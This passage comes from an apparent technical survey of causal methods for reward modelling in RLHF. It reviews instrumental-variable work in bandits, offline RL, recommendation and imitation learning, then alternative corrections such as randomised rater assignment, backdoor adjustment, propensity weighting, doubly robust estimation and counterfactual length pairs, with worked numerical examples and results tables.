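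Other causal work on reward models has used methods other than instruments. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tries to make reward models rely less on cues such as length and style. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) trains the reward model only on latent variables that are meant to capture true preferences. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) is closer to the problem of endogeneity because it uses logs in which the choice of language model is confounded. It fits reward models to these logs together with data from a randomised trial, which takes the place of an instrument. The rewards are numbers instead of choices.

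Researchers have used instruments in several neighbouring problems, though mostly in theorems and simulations.

### Bandits with endogenous features

A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and sees the reward only for the arm it picks. Standard versions assume that an arm's recorded features are uncorrelated with the unrecorded causes of its reward. *Causal Bandits* (Zhang, Chen and Singh, 2022) drops this assumption. Its example is a platform that recommends products whose sellers set the prices. Sellers may charge more when they expect strong demand, which makes price endogenous.

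The BanditIV algorithm reruns two-stage least squares each round on the data collected so far. It keeps a range of plausible coefficients for each stage and picks the arm with the highest reward under the most favourable coefficients in those ranges, so it tends to try arms whose rewards are uncertain. The instruments must meet the usual conditions, and there must be at least as many instruments as features.

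The guarantee limits regret, the total reward lost by not picking the best arm in every round. With k instruments and T rounds, regret grows no faster than k√T, apart from logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the average loss per round. A variant that sometimes picks an arm at random also gives valid confidence intervals. In 1,000 simulated runs, its 95% intervals contained the true coefficient 94.4% of the time with two instruments and 94.6% with one.

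In simulations with 50 arms and 2,000 rounds, BanditIV had lower regret and smaller estimation errors than two standard algorithms, and its advantage grew with endogeneity. The regret result is harder to interpret because the simulations have a single feature. Any positive slope therefore ranks the arms in the same order, so an inflated slope alone cannot make an algorithm pick the wrong arm. The gap in regret probably arises because BanditIV chooses an arm by its instrument, while the standard algorithms choose by the feature, which depends partly on the unobserved factor. Zhang and colleagues leave that factor's direct effect out of the regret, but a real platform that recommended expensive products would also benefit from the strong demand that made them expensive.

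Leaving this effect out makes more sense for reward models than for shopping, because writing longer answers does not make users more engaged.

Zhang and colleagues also tested BanditIV on auctions for online advertising space, using public iPinYou data. Winning an auction is endogenous because a shock that raises demand can also raise rivals' bids. The researchers suggest political advertising as an instrument because it displaces commercial advertisements, but they simulated the instrument in their test. After 2,000 rounds, the standard algorithms' estimation errors were more than three times BanditIV's at the two higher degrees of endogeneity and about 2.7 times BanditIV's at the lowest. A simulated instrument is valid by construction, so this result supports the algorithm but does not show that real auctions have a valid instrument.

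The two settings also differ in that unobserved demand in the shopping example is a property of the product, whereas the unobserved factor in preference data is a property of the rater. Random assignment is therefore enough for preference data. Recommending products at random would leave price correlated with demand, so the platform would still need an instrument.

### Learning from logged decisions

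Offline reinforcement learning often uses medical records, in which doctors have acted on information they did not write down. *Instrumental Variable Value Iteration for Causal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Fu and colleagues, 2021) studies the case where this information confounds the transitions, which are the changes in a patient's condition after treatment. Its example is deciding which mothers should give birth at hospitals with high-level neonatal intensive care. The dataset has about 180,000 records from Pennsylvania, covering mothers who had exactly two births between 1995 and 2009 and had changed address by the second.

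The instrument is the difference between a mother's travel time to the nearest high-level unit and her travel time to the nearest low-level one. It is valid if it influences where she gives birth and has no other connection with the baby's health. The second condition would fail if, for example, healthier families tended to live near large hospitals.

Liao and colleagues assume that the next state equals an unknown function of the current state and action, plus normally distributed noise. They estimate the function from the same kind of conditional moment equation that Deep IV solves, then compute the best policy for the estimated transitions. To get within ε of the best possible policy, the method needs a number of samples proportional to

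H⁴ / (μ⁴ε²),

where H is the number of decisions in each episode and μ, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the instrument (the full bound has other factors too). An instrument half as strong therefore requires 16 times as much data.

This method assumes that the reward function is known, but in RLHF the developer has to estimate the reward. The transitions are already known, because adding a word to a text gives a longer text, so the method corrects a problem that reward modelling does not have. In one extension, Liao and colleagues handle an unobserved factor that affects every step equally by subtracting each step from the next. This cancels the factor, just as a pairwise comparison cancels a rater's generosity.

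In *Statistical Estimation of Confounded Linear MDPs*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2022) study confounding in the reward, which is closer to preference learning. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of sequential decisions.) In their example, doctors give wealthier patients more expensive treatments, and these patients also tend to have better outcomes, but the records omit wealth. The reward is a weighted sum of known features plus an error term, which must average zero at every value of the instrument. The method first estimates the average features at each value of the instrument, then uses these averages to estimate the weights. With d features and n samples, the error of the resulting value estimates is at most of order √(d/n), apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that grows with the planning horizon.

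This works only if the average features vary in all d directions, so the instrument needs at least d different values. For a reward model that reads whole texts, this again means thousands of instructions. Lu and colleagues also require the instrument to be independent of the error once the state and action are known. This condition fails in the first worked example, where length and the random push together reveal exactly how engaged the user is. But the weights can be identified without it, as long as the error averages zero at each value of the instrument.

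*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2022) allows hidden factors to affect both rewards and transitions. With N recorded histories of T decisions each, the learned policy falls short of the best one in its class by order log(NT)/√(NT). The paper illustrates the method with simulated records that mimic those of kidney transplant patients. The instrument takes as many values as there are actions, so a language model choosing each word from a vocabulary of 50,000 would need an instrument with 50,000 values. The method also assumes that hidden factors do not carry over from one decision to the next, while a rater's expertise lasts for the whole conversation.

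### Random bids for advertisements

The most convincing instrument comes from a short-video company that wanted to know how its advertisements affected downloads of its app. *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) uses data from a campaign in which the company decided at random whether to bid for each chance to show an advertisement. (Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under one policy to estimate how well another would perform.) A bid could still lose to a rival, and the data did not record rivals' bids or advertisements. The instrument is the random decision whether to bid. Exclusion is plausible because users see the advertisement but not the bid.

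Suppose, with invented figures, that the advertisement appears half the time when the company bids and never when it does not. If 3% of users download the app after a bid and 2% do so without one, the estimated effect of the advertisement is

(3 − 2) / 0.5 = 2 percentage points.

Showing the advertisement to everybody would then give a download rate of 4%. This step applies the effect on users for whom the company won the auction to those for whom it lost, which Xu and colleagues justify by assuming that unobserved factors do not change the advertisement's effect.

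That assumption rules out factors such as a specialist's taste for length, which are the main source of confounding in pairwise labels. It is easier to defend for a thumbs-up on a single answer, where how generous the user generally is also matters.

For privacy reasons, Xu and colleagues tested their estimator in a synthetic environment fitted to the company's data. Its estimates stayed close to the true value, while methods that ignored confounding clearly underestimated it and did not improve with more data. But they calculated the true value with their own identification formula, which relies on the same assumptions as the estimator. The test therefore shows that the estimator works when those assumptions hold, but not whether they held for the company's users.

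A chat service could copy this design to compare two language models. It would assign each user a default model at random, let users switch, and use the default as an instrument for the model they actually used. Exclusion is easier to defend here than for a brevity instruction because the treatment is the whole model, including everything about its answers. The service could then estimate how using one model instead of the other affects outcomes such as whether users return. But it could not use that estimate to score individual responses, as a reward model must.

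### User features in recommendation

Recommender systems learn from users' reactions to items, and hidden factors can affect both which items users encounter and how they react. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Dual Latent Confounding Biases in Recommender Systems*, propose IViDR, which uses user features, such as gender, as instruments for the items. The method splits each item's numerical representation into a part that the user features predict and a residual. It then recombines the two with learned weights and adds the result to the record of users' interactions. A neural network infers further hidden factors from this record and from proxies such as the average price of a user's purchases.

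Exclusion requires user features to affect feedback only through the items. This is implausible, since men and women may rate the same coat differently. Deng and colleagues offer a proof that the features are valid instruments, but it assumes exclusion by starting from a causal graph with no arrow from the features to the feedback. They acknowledge that the assumptions are hard to validate in practice.

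A chat service that used expertise in this way could get a very misleading answer. Suppose that half of its users are experts, who approve of 70% of answers of any kind, while laypeople approve of 50%. The service gives technical answers to 60% of experts and 20% of laypeople. Technical style has no effect on approval, but the instrumental ratio is

(70 − 50) / (60 − 20) = 0.5,

as if a technical style raised approval by 50 percentage points. Simply comparing technical answers with plain ones would give a difference of about 8 points. The invalid instrument makes the error six times as large, because it attributes the whole difference between experts and laypeople to a modest difference in the answers they receive. If a developer knows a rater's characteristics, it is safer to give them to the reward model as inputs.

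IViDR nevertheless made better recommendations than the earlier methods that Deng and colleagues tested. The table shows NDCG@5, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the items users liked come near the top of the first five recommendations. The best earlier method was iDCF, which uses proxies but no instrument.

| Dataset | iDCF | IViDR, items not split | IViDR, predicted part only | IViDR, residual only | Full IViDR |
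|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat | 0.564 | 0.567 | 0.585 | 0.588 | 0.590 |
| Yahoo!R3 | 0.641 | 0.643 | 0.655 | 0.651 | 0.660 |
| KuaiRand | 0.408 | 0.410 | 0.413 | 0.415 | 0.416 |

The residual alone did about as well as the predicted part, even though an instrument that worked as intended would leave the confounded variation in the residual, which two-stage least squares discards. The better recommendations are therefore not evidence that the instrument removed confounding. IV4Rec, an earlier recommender that also uses instruments, improved on a basic model by no more than 0.003 on any of the three datasets.

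### Past states in imitation learning

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert from records of what the expert saw and did. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, predicts the expert's action from the current state. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies noise in the expert's actions that lasts for more than one step. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the example of a quadcopter pilot in a persistent wind. The wind that blew the craft off course a moment ago is still blowing, so the craft's position is correlated with the current error in its heading.

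*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) writes this noise as uₜ + uₜ₋₁, the sum of a new shock and the previous one. Suppose that the pilot corrects half of any drift s at each step:

aₜ = −0.5sₜ + uₜ + uₜ₋₁
sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + aₜ,

where the shocks are independent with variance 1. In the long run, the drift has variance 4. Its covariance with the noise in the current action is 1, because both contain uₜ₋₁. Behavioural cloning therefore estimates a slope of −0.5 + 1/4 = −0.25, and the learner corrects drift only half as strongly as the pilot.

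The instrument is the previous state, sₜ₋₁. This drift depends only on shocks up to uₜ₋₂, so it is uncorrelated with the noise in aₜ. Its covariance is −1.5 with the current action and 3 with the current drift, and dividing the first by the second gives the correct slope of −0.5. The method requires the pilot to react only to the current position and each shock to last no more than two steps. If uₜ₋₂ also affected aₜ, the analyst would have to use an older state, which would predict the current one less well.

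Swamy and colleagues develop two algorithms based on this idea. DoubIL can use a simulator, while ResiduIL needs only recorded data. Both compared favourably with behavioural cloning on simulated control tasks.

Earlier turns of a conversation could serve as a similar instrument for preference data if the confounder is a passing mood, but not if it is the rater's expertise, purpose or tastes, which influence the first prompt and still affect the last choice. Raters also remember earlier turns, which can affect the choice directly and so violate exclusion. Swamy and colleagues' model is the special case of the framework in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* where the expert does not act on any information hidden from the learner. Raters do act on such information, such as what they want the answer for.

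### How preference data differ

| Setting | Options | Data on the same option | Source of variation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BanditIV simulations | 50 arms per round, one feature | New arms each round, but one slope for all | Random draws | Number |
| Neonatal care | Two levels of hospital | About 180,000 records in total | Travel time | Later health |
| Short-video advertisements | Show or do not show | Every bidding opportunity | Random bids | Download or no download |
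| IViDR | 300 to 6,712 items | About 23 to 211 reactions per item | User features, not random | Ratings or clicks |
| Imitation learning | Continuous actions | Similar states recur | Earlier states | Numerical action |
| Language-model preference data | Practically unlimited texts | Usually one to five labels per pair | Random instructions, if the developer adds them | Choice between two responses |

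The short-video company needed just one yes-or-no instrument because it had only one effect to estimate. It also observed the same two options repeatedly, so it did not need to describe the advertisement by its features. A reward model has to generalise from features because it scores texts that no rater has seen, and an instruction usually changes many features at once.

Random variation is easier to create for preference data than in hospital studies, because a developer can randomise a language model's instructions at almost no cost, while hospitals cannot randomise where families live. Instruments are most useful when the developer cannot also assign response pairs to raters at random, mainly on a live service that adapts its answers to its users.

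Most of these methods also rely on a numerical outcome with an additive error that averages out at each value of the instrument, but a preference label records only a choice. A download is binary too, but Xu and colleagues only need to estimate the share of users who download the app, so they can work with differences in shares. A reward model has to estimate the underlying utilities, and recovering these from choices requires assumptions about the noise.

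A developer could avoid this last problem by asking raters to score each answer, as PRISM did, and subtracting one score from the other. Ordinary two-stage least squares would then apply, although raters who use more of the scale would have more influence on the estimate.

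## Corrections that do not need an instrument

An instrument depends on the exclusion restriction, while other corrections depend on different assumptions. Most of them address only rater error or rater factors that the developer has recorded. The main exception is randomisation, where the developer can make the assumption true.

### Randomising who judges what

In the example of specialists and laypeople, the fitted slope was 0.11 instead of the average taste of 0.05, because the specialists liked length more and also saw wider gaps. Now suppose that the developer puts everyone's prompts into one pool and deals them out at random. Every rater has the same chance of seeing a gap of 2 or a gap of 1, so taste is unrelated to the squared gap, and the average of cd² is the product of two averages:

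slope = E[c] · E[d²] / E[d²] = (0.05 × 2.5) / 2.5 = 0.05.

The Bradley-Terry slope falls from 0.47 to 0.20, and the fitted model now predicts the whole population's choices correctly.

Raters can undo this by skipping prompts. If laypeople skip half of the pairs with the wide gap, the slope among the remaining labels is 0.075, a bias half the size of the true slope. Developers should therefore limit skipping, or at least record it.

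Pooling a few randomised labels with many ordinary ones also achieves little. With a randomised share p, the pooled slope is 0.11 − 0.06p, so randomising a fifth of the prompts lowers it only to 0.098. (The adversarial model described earlier gained much more from a small mismatched share, but it received each rater's objective as an input.) The randomised fifth alone gives a slope of 0.05, with a wider confidence interval. It is better to estimate the slope from those labels alone, or to use them to correct a model trained on the rest.

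Random assignment does not correct rater error. Raters who mistake length for thoroughness will do so no matter who wrote the prompt. A service that learns from its users' own conversations also cannot give one user's question to another without changing what it measures.

### Recording rater factors and adjusting for them

A service whose users write their own prompts may still know something about them. Let u stand for the recorded factors, such as expertise. If these include every common cause of the responses and the choice, the share of the population that would choose A is

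Σ P(A chosen | pair, u) · P(u),

where the sum runs over the values of u. Statisticians call this backdoor adjustment. Ordinary training in effect uses P(u | pair), the mix of people who happened to see the pair, instead of P(u). In the earlier example, where experts wrote most of the prompts, 60% of the labels favoured the technical answer, and the adjustment brings this down to the 40% of all users who would choose it.

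For the specialists and laypeople, the developer would fit a slope to each group and average the two, which gives 0.05. This requires an accurate record of who belongs to each group. Suppose a questionnaire puts 20% of each group in the wrong category. The slope among recorded specialists is then 0.138, because a fifth of them are laypeople, and the slope among recorded laypeople is 0.05. The average is 0.094, so the correction removes only about a quarter of the bias. The misclassified specialists cause most of the remaining bias, because their wide gaps give them a lot of weight among the recorded laypeople.

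Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, bring backdoor adjustment to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular way of training a policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO starts from the formula for the best policy, π ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β), and solves it for the reward. Apart from a constant for each prompt, this gives

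r = β log(π/π_ref),

so the developer can put the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry model and fit them to the labels. The causal version, CDPO, adds a value of u to the prompt and averages the loss over several values drawn from P(u).

Le and colleagues tested it on two datasets. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, u is whether the task was about helpfulness or harmlessness. In the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), u is which of 18 Reddit communities a question appeared in, and the labels come from users' votes on the replies. With the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B, the share of held-out pairs ranked correctly rose from 58.6% under DPO to 64.5% on SHP, and from 60.2% to 62.9% on HH-RLHF. A larger language model also compared the policies' answers with the preferred answers in the data. The win rate rose from 55.0% to 55.5% on SHP. On HH-RLHF it fell from 58.2% to 57.5%,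 though it rose for the two smaller models.

These results are weak evidence that CDPO removes confounding. The held-out pairs come from the same source as the training data, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar showed in simulation that accuracy on such pairs can rise as confounding gets worse. A reward that fits the whole population better should, if anything, predict the choices of this particular mix of raters less well. The accuracies are all multiples of 1/256, so the test probably used 256 pairs, and each figure would then have a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

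The algorithm as published has a deeper problem. It draws values of u from P(u) and attaches each of them to the same label, regardless of the rater's actual value. A preference from a community of academics is therefore also used as an example of what anthropology enthusiasts prefer. In the example of technical answers, a flexible model trained this way would learn that 60% of experts and 60% of laypeople choose the technical one, so the average would still be 60%. To get 40%, the developer has to attach each label only to its rater's true u while fitting the model, then average over P(u).

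Even the corrected procedure would have difficulty with these datasets because the groups did not judge overlapping sets of pairs. Each Reddit question appears in only one community, and nobody with the harmlessness instructions judged the ordinary requests for help. The model would have to extrapolate how one group would judge another group's pairs.

A developer must also avoid adjusting for anything that the responses affect. For example, a rater's satisfaction at the end of a conversation partly reflects the responses, so adjusting for it as a rater characteristic can create a spurious correlation. Le and colleagues exclude such variables and leave unobserved factors to future work.

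### Weighting by the probability of giving feedback

A user who doesn't react to an answer leaves no label. If the developer knows how likely each user was to react, they can weight each reaction by one divided by that probability, so that the users who reacted also represent similar users who did not.

In the earlier example, half the users were engaged and reacted to 20% of detailed answers, while casual users reacted to 1%. Suppose 80% of engaged users and 40% of casual users like a detailed answer, so the population share is 60%. If 1,000 users see it, 100 engaged users and 5 casual users react, and 78% of the reactions are favourable. Weighting each engaged user's reaction by 5 and each casual user's by 100 makes each group count as 500 people, and the weighted share is 60%. This estimate is less precise because five people supply half of the total weight, so the 105 reactions are about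 as informative as 19 equally weighted ones.

CausalRM, a method by Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), applies this idea to clicks, copies and upvotes. It weights each training example by the inverse of the estimated probability that a user gives feedback on that response. A second part of the loss models mistaken feedback, such as a misplaced click. Its reported gains are 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, both safety benchmarks.

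Weighting with a reaction probability that depends only on the response corrects for some responses drawing more reactions than others, but not for different kinds of people reacting to each response. In the example, 10.5% of all users react to the detailed answer. If the developer has not recorded engagement, every reaction to that answer gets the same weight of about 9.5, and the favourable share stays at 78%. Weighting therefore corrects for observed rater factors that the developer uses to estimate the probabilities, but not for unobserved ones.

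The probabilities need not be exact to be useful. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), which studies ratings in recommender systems, shows that the bias in the estimated loss is the average of

(loss on a rating) × (1 − P/P̂),

where P is the true probability of seeing the rating and P̂ is the estimate. If the developer thinks that casual users react to 2% of detailed answers when the truth is 1%, those users count for half as much as they should. That is still a great improvement on treating all reactions alike.

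When a service records only favourable signals, even a complete list of users leaves the developer unsure what silence means. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* treats a copied answer as one that the user liked and also bothered to copy. If r is the probability of liking an answer and a is the probability of acting on it, a user who stays silent liked it with probability

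r(1 − a) / (1 − ra).

With r = 0.6 and a = 0.3, that is 51%, so counting silence as dislike would mislabel about half the silent cases. The method, ImplicitRM, estimates r and a with two networks and uses this formula to split each silent case between like and dislike. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, it raised R², the share of variation in the true labels that the reward model explains, from 0.55 to 0.79. The silent cases in this test were simulated from complete labels.

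Real logs are harder because the copy rate gives only the product ra. A rate of 18% fits both r = 0.6 with a = 0.3 and r = 0.9 with a = 0.2. The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes the method has already found the right split. A developer could estimate the split by asking a random sample of silent users what they thought.

### Combining randomised data with an outcome model

Many developers have a large log of confounded feedback and could afford a small randomised experiment. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, combine the two. They work with single ratings and want to know the average rating that a policy f would receive if random readers saw its texts. Their estimate has two parts:

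1. Train an outcome model ĝ on the log to predict ratings, and average its predictions over texts that f writes.
2. In the randomised data, take each rating minus its prediction, Y − ĝ(X), multiply it by P_f(X)/P_R(X), and average. P_f is the probability of the text under the policy, and P_R is its probability in the experiment.

The sum is doubly robust, meaning it is unbiased if either the outcome model or the probabilities are right. Suppose random readers give terse answers 5 out of 10 on average and detailed answers 6, and the policy writes detailed answers 80% of the time. Its true value is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.8. An outcome model trained on a confounded log might predict 5 for terse answers and 8 for detailed ones, which gives an estimate of 7.4. In an experiment with equal numbers of each, ratings of detailed answers fall 2 points below the prediction, and these answers get a weight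 of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Ratings of terse answers match the prediction, so they add nothing to the correction. The correction is therefore 0.5 × 1.6 × (−2) = −1.6, which brings the estimate to the true value of 5.8.

The correction works whatever the cause of the log's error, including unobserved rater factors. The log helps by reducing variance, since a good prediction leaves smaller residuals to average, but it may not help with a single slope. In the example of specialists and laypeople, the log gives a slope of 0.11, and regressing the randomised residuals on the gap gives −0.06. Their sum, 0.05, is the slope that the randomised data alone would have given. A developer gains more by trusting the log for most features and correcting only a few suspect ones, but that again requires assuming which features are confounded.

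Lin and colleagues tested the method with Llama 2 7B and two datasets of human ratings. In the first, people judged whether comments from Reddit and Gab were hate speech. In the second, people read texts about the Hong Kong protests and rated from 0 to 100 how far the United States should support Hong Kong. On the first dataset, the doubly robust version beat a policy trained on the outcome model alone. On the second, using the weighted ratings without an outcome model did best, with an estimated value of 26.0, compared with 25.2 for the doubly robust version and 22.3 for the outcome model alone. Ratings of the protest texts were hard to predict, so the outcome model probably added more noise than it removed.

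To simulate severe confounding, they then reversed the sign of every rating used to train the outcome model. The policy that relied on this model alone became significantly worse, but the doubly robust policy improved. They do not explain this improvement, which casts some doubt on how closely the experiment matches the theory, because the theory predicts no change in the estimate's average. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and its agreement with people was low (a Fleiss' κ of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), though people agreed with one another even less.

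Long texts are the main practical obstacle. The weight on a text is a product over all its words, so if the policy makes each of 200 words 5% more likely, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. A few texts can then dominate the estimate. Lin and colleagues stabilised the reported rewards numerically. They also replaced the known experimental probabilities with estimates from a language model, which worked better in practice but meant the estimate was no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. They left the extension to pairs for future work.

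### Pairs that differ in one feature

A developer who has decided that length should not count can teach this to the reward model directly by adding training pairs in which length and content are no longer correlated. *RRM* (Liu et al., 2025) proposed an early version of this data augmentation. It raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, from 80.61% to 84.15%, and the length-adjusted win rate of a policy trained with that model from 33.46% to 52.49%.

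Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, control the differences more tightly. They took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer and had GPT-4o-mini write about 945,000 variants. Some variants changed an answer's length but kept its meaning, for instance by adding or cutting filler, while others kept the length but made the content worse, such as by removing details. A classifier checked whether each edit had changed or preserved the meaning as intended.

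The method then discards the original labels and uses an existing reward model to rank the pairs. If the model ranks a long answer A above a short answer B, the method cuts A to the length of B, producing A′, and has the model compare A′ with B. If the ranking reverses in more than half of such comparisons, the method treats the original preference as length bias. This happened in 47.43% of pairs. For each of these, the new training data rank B above A′, and A above a version of A that has the same length but worse content.

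| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when people chose a much shorter answer | 24.9% | 49.3% |
| RewardBench, ordinary chat | 71.8% | 49.1% |
| RewardBench, average of four categories | 48.6% | 50.6% |
| Policy's win rate, adjusted for length | 19.0% | 37.2% |
| Policy's win rate, unadjusted | 28.5% | 32.6% |
| Average length of the policy's answers | 2,048 | 1,118 |

The first row is less impressive than it looks, because picking at random would get 50% on pairs where the short answer won, and a model that favours long answers does badly on those pairs. After the correction, accuracy in the four RewardBench categories ranged from 49.1% to 52.9%, which is also close to guessing. The new reward model has stopped favouring length, but on these tests it has not learned to recognise better content.

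The policy trained on the reward model did improve. Shorter answers alone do not explain the improvement. ODIN, an earlier method that Kim and colleagues reimplemented, also produced short answers, but it won only 12.2% of comparisons after the adjustment for length. Perhaps the reward model learned something about content that RewardBench does not test.

The method treats any effect of length on the choice as rater error, which is a strong assumption. No person judged the edited pairs, so the labels are not evidence of whether people agree. If A′ lost a useful explanation when GPT-4o-mini shortened A, the ranking may have reversed for a good reason. In the example of specialists and laypeople, a perfectly successful correction would give a slope of 0. That is right if length should not count, but off by 0.05 if the reward should measure the average rater's reaction. The correction would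 also remove confounding by raters' taste for length, regardless of who saw which pair, because it removes the taste itself. Confounding through other features would remain.

### Recovering the features that raters share

Counterfactual pairs require the developer to name the unwanted feature. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* examines whether disagreement among raters could reveal it instead. The paper assumes that each text has hidden features and that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of some of them. If one rater responds to features 1 to 4 and another to features 3 to 5, they share features 3 and 4. The paper proves that the shared features can be recovered, up to a reversible transformation, if the texts and the raters' weights vary enough.

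For the shared features to be the ones the developer wants, every rater must also respond to every genuine feature, and no unwanted feature may influence every rater. The first condition fails if even one rater ignores whether the sources are real, because the method would then discard source quality as a personal quirk. The second fails if every rater is somewhat impressed by length. Specialists and laypeople respond to length in opposite directions, but because both respond to it, the method would treat length as genuine, and the developer would still have to decide how to average their tastes.

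In principle, this approach could handle unobserved rater factors that are stable, such as expertise, because each rater has their own reward function and these factors are part of it. Moods and purposes that change between conversations can still confound the estimates. But estimating a function for each rater takes far more labels per person than PRISM contains, and the theorem assumes numerical rewards.

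The paper's experiments cover only the easier case in which the developer can measure the unwanted feature, so they do not test this theorem. A neural network compresses each text into two groups of numbers and learns to keep one group independent of the unwanted feature. The reward model takes only that group as input. In one experiment, which had no individual raters, the researchers added the words "Yes, you are right" mostly to correct answers in the training data and then varied how often this happened in the test data. At the worst setting, the method was right 63% of the time and an ordinary reward model 47%.

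Even this easier version would be risky for length, because the method keeps only what is independent of the unwanted feature. If longer answers usually contain more facts, the method would discard the number of facts along with length.

### Random prompts and the generator's internal representation

Even after the developer has randomised who reads which text, other features of the text can still confound the effect of the feature being studied. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) addresses this with information from inside the model that wrote the text.

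Their main example is an experiment in which 1,886 American voters rated politicians' biographies from 0 to 100. The researchers want the effect of a military background, but biographies that mention one also tend to differ in education, family and length. Their design has four steps:

1. Draw a prompt at random, such as a request for a biography of a politician with military experience, and give it to an open language model. (To study an existing biography, ask the model to repeat it word for word.)
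2. Show the text to a randomly chosen respondent and record the rating.
3. Save the model's internal representation of the text, the list of numbers from which it produced the words.
4. Train a neural network to reduce this list to a short summary of the other features that matter to respondents, and adjust for the summary.

The last step avoids the overlap failure that Feldman and colleagues found with full embeddings, because the summary leaves out the feature under study. In simulations based on the biographies, the estimates were less biased than those from earlier methods, which learn their representations from the finished text.

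The crucial assumption is separability, which means that the feature under study is not a function of the other features, nor they of it. This is plausible for military service in a candidate's biography, because a writer can add it without changing the candidate's education. The assumption is doubtful for length. If the other features include the number of facts and the average number of words per fact, length is their product, and nobody can change it while holding both fixed. The method is better suited to features such as a citation, an apology or a statement of uncertainty.

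In this design, random assignment controls for unobserved rater factors and the internal representation controls for other features of the text, but rater error remains. Imai and Nakamura extend the design to features that people perceive differently, such as whether an answer seems accurate. Because perception depends on unobserved traits of the respondent, they use the actual feature as an instrument for the perceived one. For accuracy, this requires that a false statement affect the choice only by making the answer seem inaccurate. This requirement would fail if the falsehood also made the answer more entertaining.

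### Correcting cheap labels with a trusted sample

Labels from experts who check every claim are expensive, but a few of them can help to correct many cheap ones.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, work with simple ratings of good or bad. For a response x, let μ be the probability that a rater marks it bad when it is truly good, and ν the probability that a rater marks it good when it is truly bad. If p is the true probability that it is good, the observed share of good ratings is

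(1 − μ − ν)p + ν,

and solving for p gives (observed share − ν)/(1 − μ − ν). Suppose that 70% of raters approve of a response. With μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.4, the true probability is 0.3/0.5 = 60%. For a padded answer that fools more people, with μ = 0.05 and ν = 0.5, the same approval of 70% corresponds to only 44%. A single error rate for all responses would miss this difference.

CleanRM therefore uses a small network to estimate μ and ν separately for each response. It corrects the cheap ratings using these error rates, compares the corrected ratings and their texts with the trusted sample, and adjusts the network to bring the two distributions closer. It measures closeness by optimal transport, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Finally, it trains the reward model with a loss that, if the error rates are right, equals on average the loss on the true labels.

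In the experiments, 5% of the training labels stayed clean and Pan and colleagues corrupted the rest at rates that varied by response.

| R² on clean test labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One error rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Best rival method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

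A negative R² means the reward model did worse than always predicting the average label. Most of the improvement came from letting the error rates vary. None of the 20 rival methods in the main comparison trains on the clean labels alone, so it is unclear how much the corrupted 95% contributed. Real errors may also be less regular than the simulated ones, and the method does not yet handle pairs.

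The correction is meant for rater error, but it would also correct for some confounding. If randomly chosen experts check a random sample of responses, the gap between their judgements and the cheap labels reflects every source of error in those labels. The developer does not need to know whether the source was a misleading layout or an unusual mix of raters, but does have to assume that the errors follow a simpler pattern than the reward. If μ and ν could take any value for any response, every true probability would be compatible with every observed share, and the cheap labels would add no information to the trusted ones.

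### Choosing a correction

The methods can be combined, and the right starting point depends on what the developer controls or has on record.

| What the developer has | Method | What must hold in place of exclusion | What it deals with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over who judges which prompt | Random assignment | Raters follow the assignment and label nearly everything | Unobserved and observed rater factors |
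| Accurate records about users who write their own prompts | Backdoor adjustment | The records include every common cause, and groups overlap | Observed rater factors |
| Feedback from only some users | Weighting by the probability of feedback | Recorded variables explain who reacts | Observed factors that affect who reacts |
| A large log and a small randomised experiment | Doubly robust estimation | The experimental probabilities or the outcome model are right | Unobserved rater factors, through the experiment |
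| A known feature that should not count | Counterfactual pairs | Edits change only that feature, and its influence is a mistake | Rater error about that feature |
| Many labels from each of many raters | Recovery of shared features | All raters use all genuine features and share no unwanted one | Rater error that not everyone shares, and in theory stable unobserved factors |
| An open model that writes the texts, and random prompts | Adjustment for the internal representation | The feature is separable from the rest of the text | Other features of the text, with randomisation covering rater factors |
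| A budget for a few carefully checked labels | Trusted-sample correction | The checked labels are right, and errors follow a learnable pattern | Rater error, and confounding if the sample is random |

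## Checking whether a correction worked

A developer can detect some failures of a correction without collecting new labels, so it makes sense to run those checks before the ones that need them. The easiest check of an instrument uses no labels.

### First-stage strength

The first stage involves only the instructions and the responses, so a developer can run it before paying any raters. The usual summary is the F-statistic. With n pairs, an instrument of variance 1, an estimated first-stage coefficient π̂ and a residual variance s², it is

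F = nπ̂² / s².

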